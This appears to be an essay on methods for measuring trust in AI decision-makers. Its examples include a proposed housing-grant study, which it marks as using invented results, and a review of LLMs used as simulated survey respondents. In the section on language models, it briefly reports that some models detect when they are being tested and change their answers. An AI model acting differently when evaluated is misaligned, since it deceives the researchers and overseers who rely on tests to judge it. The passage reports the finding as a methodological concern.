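Scales of trust in AI can also fail to separate qualities they treat as distinct. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used eleven items based partly on the work of Mayer and colleagues. Perceived benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the paper combined them and kept competence separate. Someone who has just encountered an AI has little basis for telling benevolence from integrity, whereas an employee who has worked for a boss for years may know that he is kind but unprincipled.

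*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Human-AI Trust Scale, which has 22 items and was developed for systems such as chatbots. The items include "The AI is reliable" and "AI is my close friend". The second makes sense for people who chat with an AI every evening, but a housing office that averaged all 22 could improve its score by making its letters chattier. The items fall into four groups (emotional attachment, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk), and an office would learn more from a separate score for each.

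Even carefully written legitimacy items can partly measure liking. Armaly had Americans answer the seven Supreme Court items, then had some of them answer again with the critical statements attributed to Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. People who liked the politician became less supportive of the Court, and those who disliked the politician became more supportive. But respondents in the Clinton group read "Hillary Clinton commented" before each statement, so some may have been giving their opinion of Clinton. To reduce the risk of measuring liking, a housing survey should ask separately whether applicants like the result, then look closely at the answers of those who don't.

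### When the same item means different things

Suppose two applicants trust the housing office equally and both rate the item "The office treated me with respect". One answers 6 out of 7 because she is thinking of the polite letter, while the other answers 3 because he is thinking of the four-month wait. If younger applicants tend to think of the letter and pensioners of the wait, the city will find a gap in trust between the age groups even if both trust the office equally.

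A trust survey has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying trust tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Sun and colleagues tested for this with people in China and the United States. The items were about equally good indicators of trust in both countries, but on some of them, Chinese and American respondents with the same underlying trust gave different answers. Simply comparing the two countries' averages on those items would be misleading.

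The problem can also affect comparisons between AI and human deciders. In the European budget experiment, an item about whether "people like me" could voice their opinions worked differently for participants who had read about an AI than for those who had read about politicians. The researchers had to allow for this in their analysis. Perhaps people understood voicing an opinion to a politician differently from voicing one to an algorithm.

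Researchers can catch some of these problems by having people explain aloud how they understood each item. Sun and colleagues held 12 interviews and two focus groups before settling on their items, but their interviewees were 26 years old on average, so a housing office would have to talk to pensioners too. It should also test the finished scale on new people. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) used responses from 455 people to find out which items belonged together and from another 479 to test whether the grouping held.

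### What people do

Giving an answer in a questionnaire costs nothing, so researchers can also look at behaviour. But behaviour has several possible explanations too.

| Behaviour | What it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the flat offered | She accepts the office's decision | She has nowhere else to live |
| Doesn't appeal a refusal | She thinks it was proper | She doesn't know how, or expects to lose |
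| Reports a rise in income, as the rules require | She thinks the office is entitled to ask | She fears a penalty |
| Pays to have a human decide | She objects to an AI decider | She thinks a human is more likely to say yes |

Attitudes can also improve without a matching change in behaviour. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* (2025) describes a field experiment in which researchers and the city council of Freetown, Sierra Leone, invited 1,809 property owners to join WhatsApp groups, where members discussed local priorities with politicians and voted on small neighbourhood projects. In *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*, a later summary for the IGC, an economic research centre, the researchers report that participants felt more heard and trusted local politicians more, whichever party they supported. But on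 average they were no more likely to pay their property tax. Payment rose by 7.4 percentage points among the mayor's supporters and fell by 4 points among her opponents.

The researchers think the groups taught people where the parties stood on a controversial tax reform. They would have concluded that the groups brought everyone closer to the government if they had used only a questionnaire, and that the groups had no effect if they had looked only at average tax payments. The questionnaire results may also overstate the value of having a say, because the control group's neighbourhoods got the same projects but only participants received a message when the work was finished.

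### Paying for a say

Researchers can learn how much people care about something by having them give up money for it. In the tax experiment in *Outcomes or participation?* (Engel, Mittone and Morreale, 2023), participants paid for a say mainly to get the result they liked. The experiment took place at the University of Trento in Italy, where 98 participants, nearly all students, could each earn up to 100 tokens. They owed 30 tokens in tax but knew that nobody would check. Ten public bodies could receive the money, from the Red Cross, which almost everyone approved of, to the army and the tax authority, which few approved of.

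Participants could offer tokens to replace the random draw for the recipient with one of three voting rules. Each named the most she would pay, and the computer then drew a price at random. If her offer was above the price, she got the voting rule and paid only that price. She therefore had no reason to understate or exaggerate how much she valued having a say.

| Average, in tokens | Random draw | Most popular body gets everything | Top three share | All share in proportion to votes |
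|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered to replace the draw | – | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Tax paid, out of 30 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 |

A token was worth about six cents, so participants valued having a say at less than 30 cents. They also offered more when they expected a result they approved of. Participants guessed which three bodies would be most popular, and the researchers estimated that someone who approved of none of the three would offer about 1.1 tokens, while someone who approved of all three would offer about 5.2.

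Engel and colleagues also conclude that having a say had some value of its own, because the differences in tax payments between rules stayed exactly the same after they adjusted for whether people expected to like the result. But the adjustment could not have changed those differences, because every participant stated a tax payment for all four rules and her expectations were the same for each. Their better evidence is that voting rules raised tax payments whether people approved of many of the ten bodies or few, though this is tentative because they ran out of people to recruit before reaching their target of 134 participants.

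If applicants pay to replace a housing AI with an official, researchers should also ask them which of the two they expect to be more generous.

### Interviews and citizens' juries

A payment or a rating doesn't reveal a person's reasons. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans about AI that gives legal advice or settles disputes. They used rating scales, but also examined which risks and benefits people saw and how people weighed them against each other. They argue that a general risk rating is superficial, since the same number could reflect a fear of errors, of bias, or of a lack of empathy. The difference would matter to a housing office, because a good audit might reassure a resident who fears errors, but not one who thinks a human should hear requests for housing.

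In a citizens' jury, a small group of residents chosen by lot spends several days questioning witnesses on both sides before making recommendations. Jurors know far more than people who answer a poll, so their approval is better evidence that a system deserves acceptance. But if 14 of 20 jurors approved of the housing AI, the share among all residents who went through the same process could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The uncertainty is greater than that range suggests, because jurors influence one another. Residents who haven't heard the witnesses may also disagree with the jury. A city could use a jury to work out what conditions to place on the AI, then survey applicants to find out how many accept it on those conditions.

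### A study for the housing office

A city could combine ratings and behaviour without gambling with anyone's flat. The study might go like this:

1. Several cities invite people on their housing waiting lists to apply for a £50 grant for household goods. Applicants agree beforehand that either an official or an AI will decide, and that they will eventually find out which.
2. A computer randomly sends each application to an official or to the AI. Both score applications from 0 to 100 under the same published rules and write their own reasons.
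3. The computer also randomly places each application in a round with a pass mark of either 30 or 70. Most applications score in between, so chance largely determines who wins, and the letter can truthfully state the score and the pass mark.
4. Half of the letters name the decider. The rest leave it out for now, which separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label.
5. Applicants rate the reasons, the procedure, the office's right to decide in this way, and how happy they are with the result. Each also gets £5 and says how much of it she would give up to have an official decide her next application, using the random price from the tax experiment.
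6. The office counts the appeals that arrive in the first two weeks. It then tells everyone who decided, and allows another two weeks for appeals.

Housing officials read the same letters and files without knowing who wrote the letters, and say whether they would sign each letter and defend it at an appeal. They answer before learning anyone else's verdict, unlike the pension specialists who already knew which model was right. Another official scores each application independently, so the researchers can calculate the AI's prediction accuracy. The researchers also rerun the AI on altered copies of the files to test whether the reasons it gives are the ones behind its decisions.

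Two deciders, two kinds of letter and two pass marks make eight groups. The number of people needed in each depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose this is 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.3 points on a seven-point scale where the standard deviation is 1.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold, the calculation is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people per group

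The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call *power*. A study with eight groups needs about 3,100 applicants. If half of them win, the grants cost about £78,000. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many applicants.

No city has that many housing officials. With 20 officials reading only AI letters and 20 reading only human ones, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A better design would have each official read many letters of both kinds, so that researchers can compare her ratings of the two.

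The results in this table are invented. They combine both pass marks, except for appeals, which cover only the refused applicants.

| Invented results | Official, not named | AI, not named | Official, named | AI, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter gives good reasons (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| The office had the right to decide this way (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Refused applicants who appealed | 18% | 17% | 17% | 27% |
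| Average offer to have an official next time | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.80 | £1.60 |

Applicants who didn't know the source of the reasons thought the AI's were better. Applicants who knew the source thought the reasons were equally good, but rated the office's right to decide one point lower when the AI had decided. Better letters probably wouldn't remove that objection, but having an official review each case might.

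Applicants who knew the source were also more likely to appeal the AI's refusals than the officials', by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The higher offers are harder to interpret, because some applicants may expect officials to be more generous. If those who expected no difference also offered about £1.60, applicants would seem to be objecting to the AI itself.

Suppose the AI's results also matched the independent official's 90% of the time in both AI columns. Naming the AI in the letter would then raise appeals from 17% to 27% with no change in accuracy. The lower rate wouldn't justify the city hiding the AI's role, since people can't object to an AI they don't know about.

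The officials might disagree with the applicants. If they would sign 85% of their colleagues' letters but only 70% of the AI's, because the rest cited the wrong rule, the applicants' high opinion of the AI's reasons would be partly undeserved. Acceptance may also depend on the stakes, since a family that accepts losing £50 might still contest losing a flat.

### Could language models answer instead?

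Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, reviewed the use of language models to simulate people and advise against relying on it. Their advice applies to a city that wants to save time by having a model fill in the questionnaire as 3,100 imaginary applicants instead of recruiting real ones. One model scored as introverted on one personality test and extraverted on another. Models also represented people in the United States more accurately than people in Japan or South Africa. Some models can detect that they are being tested and change their answers, which would be a problem in a study of whether people object to AI.

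Wang and colleagues also offer less convincing evidence that models play their roles poorly. They cite a finding that personas, meaning descriptions of who is answering, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in human answers. That figure describes differences between humans. If age, income and politics explain so little of what people think, even a perfect model that knew only those facts couldn't predict the rest.

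Le and colleagues had language models play organisations affected by AI policy. The models took a particular action 5.8% of the time when no partner made a proposal, 35.5% when a partner argued for the action, and 40.5% when the instructions merely listed it as an option, so the arguments seem to have added nothing. If simulated applicants behaved like this, they would be useless for testing whether a letter's reasons are convincing, although judging a letter is a different task from choosing an organisation's next move.

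Predictions of benefit and harm were also worse, by 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, when each stakeholder had its own simulated agent than when one model considered all the stakeholders together. A city might therefore learn more by asking a model how pensioners and parents would respond than by having it pretend to be each in turn.

Researchers often don't check their simulations against real people. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 studies with simulated agents, 15 of which checked only whether their results seemed plausible. The choice of model could also affect the results, since Engel found that models differ from people, and from one another, in how readily they sacrifice one person to save several.

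Most of this evidence comes from outdated models, such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may imitate people better. But even a perfect imitation could only predict whether applicants would accept the AI, and the applicants themselves would still have to consent.

Simulated applicants could still help with preparation, for instance by showing which items are ambiguous. The researchers could also simulate the whole study and publish the results before recruiting anyone. If the simulation predicted that naming the AI would raise appeals by 2 points, but the rise among real applicants was 10, other cities would know not to substitute simulated applicants for their own residents.
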